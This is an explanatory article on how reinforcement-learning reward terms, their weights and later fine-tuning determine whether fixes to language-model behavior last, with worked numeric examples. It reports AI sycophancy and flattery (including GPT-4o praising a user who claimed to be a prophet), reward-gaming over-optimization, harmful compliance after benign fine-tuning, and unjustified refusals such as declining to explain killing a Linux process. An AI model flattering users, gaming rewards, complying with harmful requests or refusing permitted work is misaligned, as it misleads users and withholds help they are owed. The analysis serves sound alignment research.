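# Behavioral fixes in language models as a balance among competing reward terms

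## How several rewards shape one model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic release these models as chat assistants and revise them often. Many revisions aim to correct a bad habit, such as flattering people, helping with crimes, or refusing harmless questions. Developers usually do this by training the model further and giving answers that show the habit lower scores than answers that don't. But those scores compete with scores for correctness, helpfulness, and whether users liked the reply. On one view, a correction lasts only while the scores against the habit outweigh the scores in its favor. To judge that view, readers need to know where the scores come from, how developers combine them, and when they affect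 the model.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then Jeb Bush and John McCain, an internet gambling law, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, gave only the name and the dates in office.

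Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, normally starts with fine-tuning on example answers. People or existing models write good replies to sample prompts, and the network learns to predict those replies as it earlier learned to predict web pages. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method most later models built on, used roughly ten thousand examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models.

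In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes its own reply, and a score for the whole reply determines how the parameters change. Fine-tuning on examples supplies particular words to imitate, whereas a score only pushes the model toward or away from the answer it wrote. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes updating ChatGPT this way, so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In a small research run reported in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), each update used five attempts at each of 128 prompts, and the run ended after 30 updates, for a total of about 19,000 scored answers.

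### Where the scores come from

The classic source of reward is a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network trains on many thousands of these picks until it can score any answer with a single number, higher for the kind of answer people preferred. During reinforcement learning, this network scores the answers because people could never read them all. Lambert estimates that one human comparison also costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent.

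A reward model also learns whatever its raters happened to favor. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators at OpenAI who ranked replies to messages about self-harm. Some preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people in other countries.

The team instead wrote the rules down and had a language model apply them. They broke their policy on refusals into yes-or-no statements, for instance that the response contains a short apology or criticizes the user's request. A grader model then estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer. How well this works depends heavily on the grader. Against labels the researchers assigned by hand, the smallest grader they tried was right 44 percent of the time and the largest 94 percent. Developers now also write rules, called rubrics,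 for single prompts. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. It has hard rules (exactly five, each from a different culture) and softer ones about clarity and style.

Some answers need no judgment because a program can check them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, including when the program can't parse the answer. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) uses pattern-matching code to check business figures and formatting. Such checks are consistent and take little compute, but they only cover what a program can recognize.

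User feedback can also serve as a reward. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI has used the clicks as a reward because it reasoned that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Such reactions are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from Meta's assistant, which only about one message in a thousand received. The team trained a model on a million examples to predict the heart, adding positive cases so that a tenth of the examples had one. The model gave low scores to some proper refusals, since users rarely give a refusal a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team left the bias in and relied on a separate safety reward to offset it.

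### One answer, three scores

A reward term is one of several scores used in training (OpenAI calls it a "reward signal"). Developers multiply each term by a number, its weight, and then add the results. OpenAI says the set of signals and their relative weighting "shapes the behavior we get at the end of ..."

In a hypothetical case, a user writes that $1,000 at 4 percent interest will be $1,400 after a year, says they have already told their family, and asks the model to confirm it. The model generates two replies. One kindly corrects the figure to $1,040, and the other congratulates the user on getting it right. A program checks the figure in each reply, a grader model checks for a courteous tone, and a third model predicts how likely the user is to give a thumbs-up.

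| Reward term | Weight | Reply that corrects | Reply that agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figure (automatic check) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Courteous tone (grader model) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Predicted thumbs-up (user feedback) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum | | 1.6 | 0.9 |

For the correcting reply, the sum is 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.6. The agreeing reply gets 0.9, so training makes the correcting reply more likely and the agreeing reply less likely. But two of the three terms score the agreeing reply higher. Training discourages flattery here because one heavily weighted term counts against it, not because the scheme forbids it.

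The agreeing reply is plainly wrong, yet it also earns more than half as many points as the correcting one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training an AI agent that uses software tools, describes this as the built-in weakness of a weighted sum. The agent's reward gave points for a correct answer and more points for conduct, such as keeping costs down and avoiding redundant steps. The conduct points did not depend on the answer being correct and were often easier to earn, so the model could neglect correctness and still score well.

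Real systems differ in how literally they add rewards together. For every answer, Mu and colleagues multiplied each of the grader's probabilities by a weight and added the total to a reward model's score. Han and colleagues set weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted hearts. But each of their reward models scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the three rewards affected the same parameters but were never added together. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, the grader and the automatic checks scale the reward model's score up or down. Lambert describes several leading 2026 recipes that first train specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train a single final model to match them all. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Treating the rewards for models like these as a single weighted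 sum is a simplification, and probably a large one.

### Why training stays near the starting point

Developers usually keep the model close to its base policy, which is the model as it stood before this round of reinforcement learning. In the simplest recipe, that is the version fine-tuned on examples. The usual method is a penalty that lowers the reward as the probability the model gives each token (a word or part of a word) drifts from the probability the base policy would have given it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applies this penalty at every token to limit over-optimization.

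Over-optimization happens because the score is a stand-in for what developers want. Early in training, answers that score higher are mostly better. Later the model finds answers that score well but that nobody wants, such as long, confident and empty ones, or in bad cases repeated text and sudden changes of language. Han and colleagues saw a mild version. People tend to leave a heart when a chat is ending, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. With the largest weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and the assistant sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who hadn't finished. This happened even though the run included a penalty for drifting, which slows over-optimization but does not rule it out.

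Staying close to the starting model also protects what it could already do. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of earlier skills closely tracked the distance from the starting model (R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the penalty protects only what the starting model contains, so it won't restore an earlier correction that the starting model lacks.

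### Scores act in training, not in deployment

A model's parameters stay fixed after its developer releases it, so it does not return to an old behavior by itself. A thumbs-down on a ChatGPT reply does not change the model that wrote it, though it may have an effect months later if OpenAI includes it in the data for another round of training.

Developers can still make changes that users notice without altering the parameters of the model that writes the reply. They can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than changes in post-training. GPT-5 also launched with a router, which selects one of several models to answer. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as users switching models.

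A correction may be weakened or lost whenever the developer trains the model again, which happens often. "Each update involves new post-training," OpenAI wrote of ChatGPT in May 2025, by which time GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year. Staff often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. If an update restarts from the pretrained model, an earlier correction returns only if the new examples and rewards produce it again. If the update continues from the last release, the correction is present at the start, but the new rewards may weaken it. OpenAI describes post-training as beginning from a pretrained model, which fits a restart better but doesn't show that every update works that way.

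Cursor, the developer of an AI coding tool, described a system that turns users' interactions into rewards and produces a new version of its model about every five hours. Each version has fixed parameters, though from outside the model might seem to change while in use. Each retraining could undo an earlier correction.

### Terms for better and worse behavior

A fix is a change in training after which a known bad behavior becomes rarer on a stated measure. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, measured sycophancy fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5. A test score that resembles the training reward may improve more than the behavior does, so OpenAI's sample of early live traffic is a useful second check. In that sample, sycophancy was 69 percent less common for free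 users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Lambert cites an exchange with the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon withdrew. A user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this incredibly powerful.

A regression, meaning a worse result on some measure than the model's previous version had, may undo only part of an earlier gain. When OpenAI released gpt-5.1-instant in November 2025, it reported that the model did slightly worse on its mental health test than the October version of GPT-5's instant model, but still better than the August version.

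The violation rate is the share of a model's responses that break the developer's content rules. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, before counting any other safeguards. That is a violation rate of about one response in 2,100.

An unjustified refusal is the opposite error, in which the model declines a request that the rules allow. In a well-known 2023 case that Lambert reproduces, someone asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program, and the model declined to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being." A model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero, which is one reason to track the two errors side by side. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* does this in its table of safety results.

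## The claim, its premises and the rival explanations

The view that corrections depend on a balance of rewards has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The behavior that comes out of reinforcement learning depends on the combined reward, not on any single reward term.
2. At least one reward term gives higher scores to responses that show the bad behavior.
3. The fix consists of a counterweight, meaning a reward term that disfavors a behavior which another term favors.
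4. Later updates change the reward terms, their weights or the training data.
5. So the fix lasts only while the counterweight prevails.

Whether training favors a behavior depends on the reward gap, which is the average reward of responses that show the behavior minus the average reward of responses that don't. In the $1,000 deposit example, the gap for agreeing with the wrong figure was −0.7. Without the automatic check, it would have been +0.3, and training would have favored agreement even though nobody had added a reward for it.

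Premises 1 to 3 only describe what would happen if the counterweight stopped prevailing. Premise 4 makes that likely, and it is hard to dispute for a product whose developer retrains it every few months. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o includes every element of the argument. A new reward based on users' clicks sometimes favored agreeable replies, and the update as a whole weakened an older reward that "had been holding sycophancy in check."

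Premise 1 needs a qualification, because the outcome also depends on the policy that training starts from. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. If the base policy almost never shows a habit, training has few chances to reinforce it, and a fix may last for some time after the reward term that opposed the habit is removed.

### Every fix, or only some

The strong version of the claim is that all behavioral fixes work this way. It requires premises 2 and 3 to hold for every fix, so a single lasting fix that left nothing to outweigh would refute it. It also requires reading premise 1 strictly, to mean that the combined reward determines the behavior regardless of where the model started.

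The weak version is that some fixes work this way. It requires premises 2 and 3 to hold only in some cases, and the combined reward needs only to have some effect. Both versions need premise 4 to predict trouble rather than just describe how it could arise. The weak version is much easier to support but less useful, since a developer who accepts it still has to find out which kind of fix a given model has. The claim that most fixes work this way would be more useful, but establishing it would take a survey of fixes, since one well-documented failure isn't enough.

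If "counterweight" meant anything that makes a habit rarer, the strong version would be true by definition and no evidence could count against it. The claim is testable only if a counterweight is a reward term that a developer could remove from the sum.

### Fixes that remove the cause

Annotators preferred replies with a US suicide hotline number. A developer could leave their rankings alone and add a counterweight, such as a penalty for giving American numbers to people elsewhere. Alternatively, it could have the same replies ranked again under better instructions and retrain the reward model. If the new rankings no longer favor the American number, there is no reward left to outweigh, so changing the weights later can't revive the preference.

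OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case in which the company's models increasingly used metaphors about goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5 percent of all responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". The reward for that personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI removed this reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, rather than keeping the reward and adding a penalty for goblins.

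Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins became more common without them too, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the example answers for GPT-5.5, and it warns that a habit can spread when developers reuse a model's outputs as examples. Once that happens, removing the reward addresses only part of the cause.

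OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the source of the model's mentions of goblins, so it added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that suppresses them. The instruction doesn't change the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it for users who want the mentions restored.

Anthropic used both kinds of remedy on one problem, which it describes in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. About 150,000 transcripts from its own published experiments on deceptive AI had ended up in Claude Opus 4's pretraining data. An early version of the model sometimes treated the fiction as fact, and mentioned a made-up poultry company as though it were involved in the model's training. Anthropic counteracted the transcripts' effect by training the model on the same prompts with normal answers, which largely but not completely ended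 the behavior. It also began marking such transcripts so that developers can exclude them from pretraining, which is meant to keep the cause out of future models.

The strong version is therefore probably false, although the goblin fix is recent and OpenAI has not shown that it will last. The weak version seems more plausible, partly because removing a cause can require giving up something useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, pointed out in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that OpenAI's account of the April 2025 failure did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. As long as that reward remains part of the total and favors agreement, something else has to counteract it.

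### Later training can overwrite a fix

A habit can return even when no reward favors it. The same parameters produce all of a model's behavior, so training for one purpose may disturb what earlier training achieved for another.

The best-known evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary, harmless example answers, going through each dataset once. Before and after training, they tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share rated 5. Training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, raised the rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo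 and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2. Training on Dolly, a similar collection, raised it to 23.9 and 12.1 percent, respectively.

This training had no reward terms, so no term can have outweighed another. But Qi and colleagues left open whether the models forgot their safety training or whether the new examples, all of them helpful, made the models favor helpfulness over harmlessness. The second explanation would still be a kind of competition, but between examples instead of rewards. They also mixed refusals of harmful requests into the Alpaca data. With 250, 500 and 1,000 refusals, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8, 19.7 and 22.1 percent, so adding more did not bring it back to 5.5 percent.

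*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models tend to revert toward their pretraining. The paper treats a model as a compressor of its training data and shows that training on a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each older dataset roughly in inverse proportion to the older dataset's size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens on the order of a thousand times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. The proof assumes that the data follow a particular distribution, which the team lists as its main theoretical limitation.

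Their experiments support the same conclusion. They saved three successive stages of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier stages on the outputs of later ones and later stages on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later stages on earlier outputs gave the lower training loss (prediction error) in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes large and once only 0.1719 versus 0.1721. They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more good training started out better and deteriorated faster. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But because this second experiment trained models on the opposite behavior, it shows how quickly such training undoes a fix and doesn't show that a fix fades without it.

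Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a related result without relying on a pull toward pretraining. In their analysis, two forces change a model's chance of answering well during fine-tuning on examples. One is a rebound, which in the simplest case equals

−π⁺ Σᵢ (π̃⁺ᵢ)² + π⁻ Σᵢ (π̃⁻ᵢ)²

Here π⁺ is the probability that the model's answer is good, and π⁻ is the probability that it is bad. The terms π̃⁺ᵢ and π̃⁻ᵢ are the probabilities that token i comes next in a good answer and in a bad one, so each sum is large when the model repeats a few stock phrases. If a model nearly always answers well and in the same words, the negative part dominates and the rebound works against the fix. A model that nearly always answers badly rebounds toward good behavior for the same reason.

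The other force comes from the new examples, and depends on whether they look more like the model's good answers or its bad ones. That would help explain why harmless data do damage, because a cheerful numbered list looks more like compliance with a harmful request than like a refusal. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarizes earlier work by He, Xia and Henderson that is consistent with this explanation. They concluded that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm.

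Huang and colleagues also found that models relearned a lost behavior faster than they had first learned it. So a fix that no longer shows in a model's answers may still have left traces in its parameters.

Recent work confirms the erosion but finds that it does not always occur. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised average harmful rates from 1–5 percent to 19–31 percent. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all with harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. When the team used a light form of fine-tuning on seven of the models, the Alpaca dataset weakened refusals in all 21 runs. Math word problems and medical exam questions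 mostly did not weaken them, though the word problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found that the same word problems made the older Llama-2 and Mistral models easier to attack.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning had removed the models' ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell the two apart using each original model's internal activity, and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared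 with 87 percent in models whose refusals had held. Information about harm was still present in the models that refused less often, so if training overwrote something, it was the step from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it.

All of this concerns fine-tuning on examples. Reinforcement learning seems to harm safety less. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied models trained with rewards for correct math answers or working code. Using a simplified model of how answers arise, they prove that safety does not change if an answer's chance of earning the reward is statistically independent of its safety. The counterweight view would predict the same for a reward that safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to earn. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3 points after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 after fine-tuning on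 examples.

The average makes reinforcement learning look somewhat better than it should, because it includes models that started out giving harmful answers very often and then improved. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is a more relevant case because it had already been post-trained as an assistant. On the largest test, of 1,000 prompts, 9.9 percent of its answers were harmful. That share rose to 15.7 percent after reinforcement learning on math, and to 27.5 and 50.3 percent in two versions that other teams had fine-tuned on examples. The datasets differed as well as the methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Still, overwriting looks like a serious rival explanation wherever an update includes new example answers, as ChatGPT's updates do, and a weaker one where only the rewards changed.

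### The data, the rules or the test may have changed

Sometimes a fix disappears because the developer left it out of the new model's training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 followed harmful system prompts surprisingly often. They almost always complied when the prompt set them up to sell sham medical products through an advice app. Anthropic then found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. The final model followed such prompts much less often, at a rate similar to earlier Claude models. Anthropic doesn't think the missing dataset was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to solve the problem.

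Changed data can also affect the model through the rewards. If an update includes fewer prompts where a counterweight makes a difference, the counterweight's effective weight falls, meaning that it moves the model less even though its coefficient is the same. Premise 4 covers this case. Changed data are a rival explanation only when they affect the model directly, through missing or misleading examples.

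A developer may also loosen its rules on purpose. If a company decides to allow graphic violence in fiction, its model's violation rate under the old rules will rise even though nothing has gone wrong. Documented examples are scarce. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on AI sycophancy notes that OpenAI dropped "mass manipulation" from its pre-deployment risk framework in April 2025, ten days before the sycophantic update. But that framework covers dangers OpenAI assesses before release, not what ChatGPT may say, so the change shows only that developers do narrow their standards.

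Finally, a model may seem worse only because the test changed. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states that its safety results come from improved evaluations and "are not directly comparable" with those in earlier model cards. Even small differences in the test can change the result. Qi and colleagues measured a harmfulness rate of 1.8, 4.5 or 5.5 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo before any fine-tuning, depending on the system prompt. In the study by Cho and colleagues, one automatic judge rated a fine-tuned model as more harmful than before on a set of hate speech prompts, while another rated it as less harmful. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), an apparent loss of common sense after fine-tuning was an artifact of the answer format.

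### What changing one reward term would show

In principle, a developer can distinguish between these explanations by retraining the model with one reward term changed and the base policy, data, rules and test kept the same. Changing the term that supposedly outweighed the fix is more informative about the cause than adding a strong new penalty, which will probably make a habit rarer whatever brought it back.

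If the counterweight explanation is right, removing that term from the failed update's training should make the habit rare again. Adding it to the last good version's training should bring the habit back, and raising or lowering its weight should make the habit more or less common. If instead later training overwrote the fix, examples went missing, or the developer loosened its rules, none of these changes should matter much. The exception is a loosened rule that the developer applied through a reward, for instance by editing a grader's instructions, in which case restoring the old grader would restore the old behavior. If only the test changed, the last good version should also score worse on the new test, without retraining.

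Consider an invented company with a homework assistant that is supposed to give hints. Version 1 gave away the full solution in 30 percent of test chats because its helpfulness reward came from raters who liked full solutions. For version 2 the company added a grader that takes off points for them, and the rate fell to 6 percent. Version 3 also had a reward for students clicking "solved it", along with new example answers and a revised test. Its rate was 19 percent. On each explanation, the company should expect roughly the following rates on the revised test:

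| Explanation | Version 3 retrained without the click reward | Version 2 retrained with the click reward | What else should undo the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The click reward outweighed the hint grader | 6% | 19% | A higher weight for the hint grader |
| New example answers overwrote the fix | 19% | 6% | Leaving out the new examples |
| The company dropped its examples of good hints | 19% | 6% | Putting them back |
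| The company now allows full solutions to practice questions | 19% | 6% | Restoring the old rule |
| The revised test counts long hints as solutions | 19% | 19% | Scoring both versions on the old test |

Halving the weight of the click reward should give a rate between 6 and 19 percent if the explanation in the first row is right, and leave it at 19 under the others. The three middle rows have the same predicted rates, so experiments on this reward can't distinguish them. The company would have to change the examples, or check whether the rise is confined to practice questions. It should also repeat each run, because a difference of 13 points between two single runs could be luck. Among the models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned, runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had compliance rates a median of 5 points apart, and 26 points apart in one case.

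If the result without the click reward were 12 percent, that would suggest two causes at once. This is plausible because OpenAI and Anthropic each suspected more than one cause in their cases.

To test the strong version, the company would have to correct the original cause. It could collect new ratings from people who know that a good hint is worth more than a full solution, retrain the helpfulness reward on them, and remove both the hint grader and the click reward. If the rate stayed near 6 percent, the fix would not depend on an opposing reward. But if the company then restored the click reward, and students clicked "solved it" mostly after full solutions, the habit could return with no hint grader to oppose it.

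## How reward terms add up, and what a new one does to the others

In the homework company's table, the click reward either outweighed the hint grader or had no effect. Real updates mostly fall between those extremes. How far a habit returns depends on the size and weight of each reward, how hard training pushes the model, and how common the habit was beforehand. A short formula relates these factors for an idealized form of reinforcement learning, but the algorithms developers use depart from that ideal in ways that affect whether a fix lasts.

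### The best policy for a given reward

Consider a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base policy writes answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the weighted sum of the reward terms for that answer. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base policy tries to maximize

Σ π(y) R(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. A larger β makes the penalty smaller, so β stands for the strength of optimization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define β this way. Many other papers multiply the penalty by β, so their β is the inverse of this one.

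*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation attaches a multiplier λ to that constraint, differentiates with respect to each π(y), and sets the result to zero. In the notation used here, that gives

R(y) − (1/β)(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

So log[π(y)/π₀(y)] equals βR(y) plus a constant that is the same for every answer, and the best policy is

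π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(βR(y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, training multiplies each answer's base probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats this as a generalized form of Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior belief and the reward in the role of evidence.

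The formula also implies that a penalty can make a habit rare but can't remove it. Any answer the base policy sometimes gives keeps a probability above zero, however badly it scores.

The formula assumes that training can adjust the policy for each prompt separately and continues until the policy stops improving. In practice, networks share parameters across prompts, and developers stop training earlier. Shapira and colleagues note that standard algorithms are designed to approximate the formula's optimum when they run close to convergence, so the formula is a reasonable first guide to what a change in rewards will do.

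### A worked example

Suppose that every answer either flatters the user or doesn't, and that all flattering answers earn the same reward, as do all the others. Dividing the formula for one kind by the formula for the other cancels Z. Taking logarithms then gives

log-odds after = log-odds before + β(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …)

The log-odds of a probability p are log[p/(1 − p)], gₖ is the reward gap of term k, and wₖ is its weight. Each reward term adds its own amount to the log-odds, and amounts for and against the habit offset each other.

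Say the base policy flatters in 30 percent of its answers, which is a log-odds of −0.85, and β is 2. The developer trains with one reward term that has weight 1 and a gap of −1.0. This lowers the log-odds by 2, to −2.85, and the flattery rate falls to 5.5 percent. That is the fix. For the next version the developer starts again from the same base policy and adds a reward based on user feedback, with a gap of +1.2. (Users tend to approve of agreement, for reasons that a later section covers.) The result depends on how the developer sets the weights:

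| Old weight | New weight | Combined gap | Flattery rate | Rate with the old term alone at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 1/2 | −0.40 | 16% | 5.5% |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | −0.27 | 20% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | +0.10 | 34% | 14% |

The last column separates the effect of dilution, in which the old term loses weight to make room for the new one, from the new term's own pull toward flattery. With weights of 1 and 1/2 there is no dilution, and the pull alone raises the rate from 5.5 to 16 percent. With equal halves, dilution raises the rate to 14 percent and the pull raises it further, to 34 percent, which is higher than before the fix. In log-odds, those increases are 1.0 and 1.2.

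A new reward term can dilute the existing ones even if it doesn't favor flattery. If the new term scored tidy formatting, with a gap of exactly zero, giving it half the weight would still raise the flattery rate to 14 percent. A developer who checked whether each new reward favored flattery would find no problem with this one.

The weights 1 and 1/2 have the same ratio as 2/3 and 1/3, but the rates differ. Scaling both weights down by a third has the same effect as lowering β from 2 to 4/3. It weakens all the rewards relative to the penalty for leaving the base policy, so the model moves back toward the base policy's rate of flattery, which is 30 percent in this example.

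The example also shows that the phrase "while the counterweight prevails" overstates how long the fix holds. In the second row the counterweight still prevails, since the combined gap is negative, but flattery has nearly tripled. The gap turns positive only when the new term's weight exceeds five sixths of the old term's weight, and by then most of the fix is gone. To hold the rate at 5.5 percent with the new term at 1/2, the developer would have to raise the old term's weight from 1 to 1.6.

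The sign of the combined gap sets the direction of the change, and β, the strength of optimization, scales its size. With weights of 1/2 each, raising β from 2 to 20 would increase the flattery rate from 34 to 76 percent, even though the combined gap is only +0.1. With weights of 1 and 1/2, the same increase in β would almost eliminate flattery.

The rate also depends on the starting model. If the developer continues from the fixed model and penalizes drift from it, the base rate is 5.5 percent rather than 30. Training with both terms at weight 1/2 then gives 6.6 percent. Dropping the old term without adding anything leaves the rate at 5.5 percent, because the fix is now part of the base policy. But repeated training on user feedback alone undoes the fix. One update with only the user-feedback term, at weight 1/2, raises the rate from 5.5 to 16 percent, and a second such update raises it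 to 39.

### When answers of the same kind earn different rewards

In practice, flattering answers don't all earn the same reward, so the gap in average reward can be misleading. Shapira and colleagues prove that flattery becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(βR) is higher among flattering answers than among the others. When β is small, this amounts to comparing average rewards, but when β is large, the few highest-scoring answers mostly determine the result.

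Suppose that honest answers always earn 0, while nine in ten flattering answers earn −1 and the tenth earns +3. Flattery earns −0.6 on average, so a developer who checked only the average would expect training to discourage it. With β at 0.5, the flattery rate barely moves from 30 percent. With β at 2, it rises to 95 percent, and nearly all of it is the kind that earned +3. To help much, a counterweight would have to penalize that kind of flattery, because one that penalizes only the clumsy answers earning −1 would do little even if it were given more weight.

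Shapira and colleagues also show that the change in the rate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the base rate on that prompt. A new reward should therefore do the most damage on prompts where p was already close to one half.

### What happens to the sum inside GRPO

Many developers now train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16. A program adds up the weighted reward terms for each answer, subtracts the group's average total, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the totals vary. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

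The division discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, illustrates this with two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. So when the other answer fails both rewards, an answer that satisfies both gets the same advantage as an answer that satisfies only one.

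The team's alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward separately, multiplies each result by its weight, and then adds them. A final step rescales the sums across the batch of prompts so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before this step, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41.

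GRPO's division also changes the policy that training converges to. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that this policy does not have the exponential form derived above. In groups of two, only the sign of the reward difference matters. For large groups and a question with two possible answers, they derive a minimum probability for the better-scoring answer that depends only on the strength of the drift penalty. At common settings, they expect the rewards to matter much more than the base policy. Removing the division and changing how GRPO computes the penalty together restore the exponential form.

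In the flattery example, when the totals take just two values, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. Combined gaps of −1.00, −0.40 and −0.27 would produce the same advantages in any given group, and a gap of +0.10 would produce exactly the opposite ones. The fix would hold until the gap changed sign and then reverse, rather than eroding gradually from 5.5 to 34 percent. Real answers also differ in accuracy, length and other ways, which adds to the standard deviation and makes the size of the gap matter again. Still, a fix trained with GRPO could look sound in tests when its margin was nearly gone.

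The division is less of a concern with a single reward that is either 0 or 1. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that in this case GRPO still maximizes an increasing function of the chance of a correct answer. The trouble comes from combining several rewards that vary by different amounts.

### Set weights and effective weights

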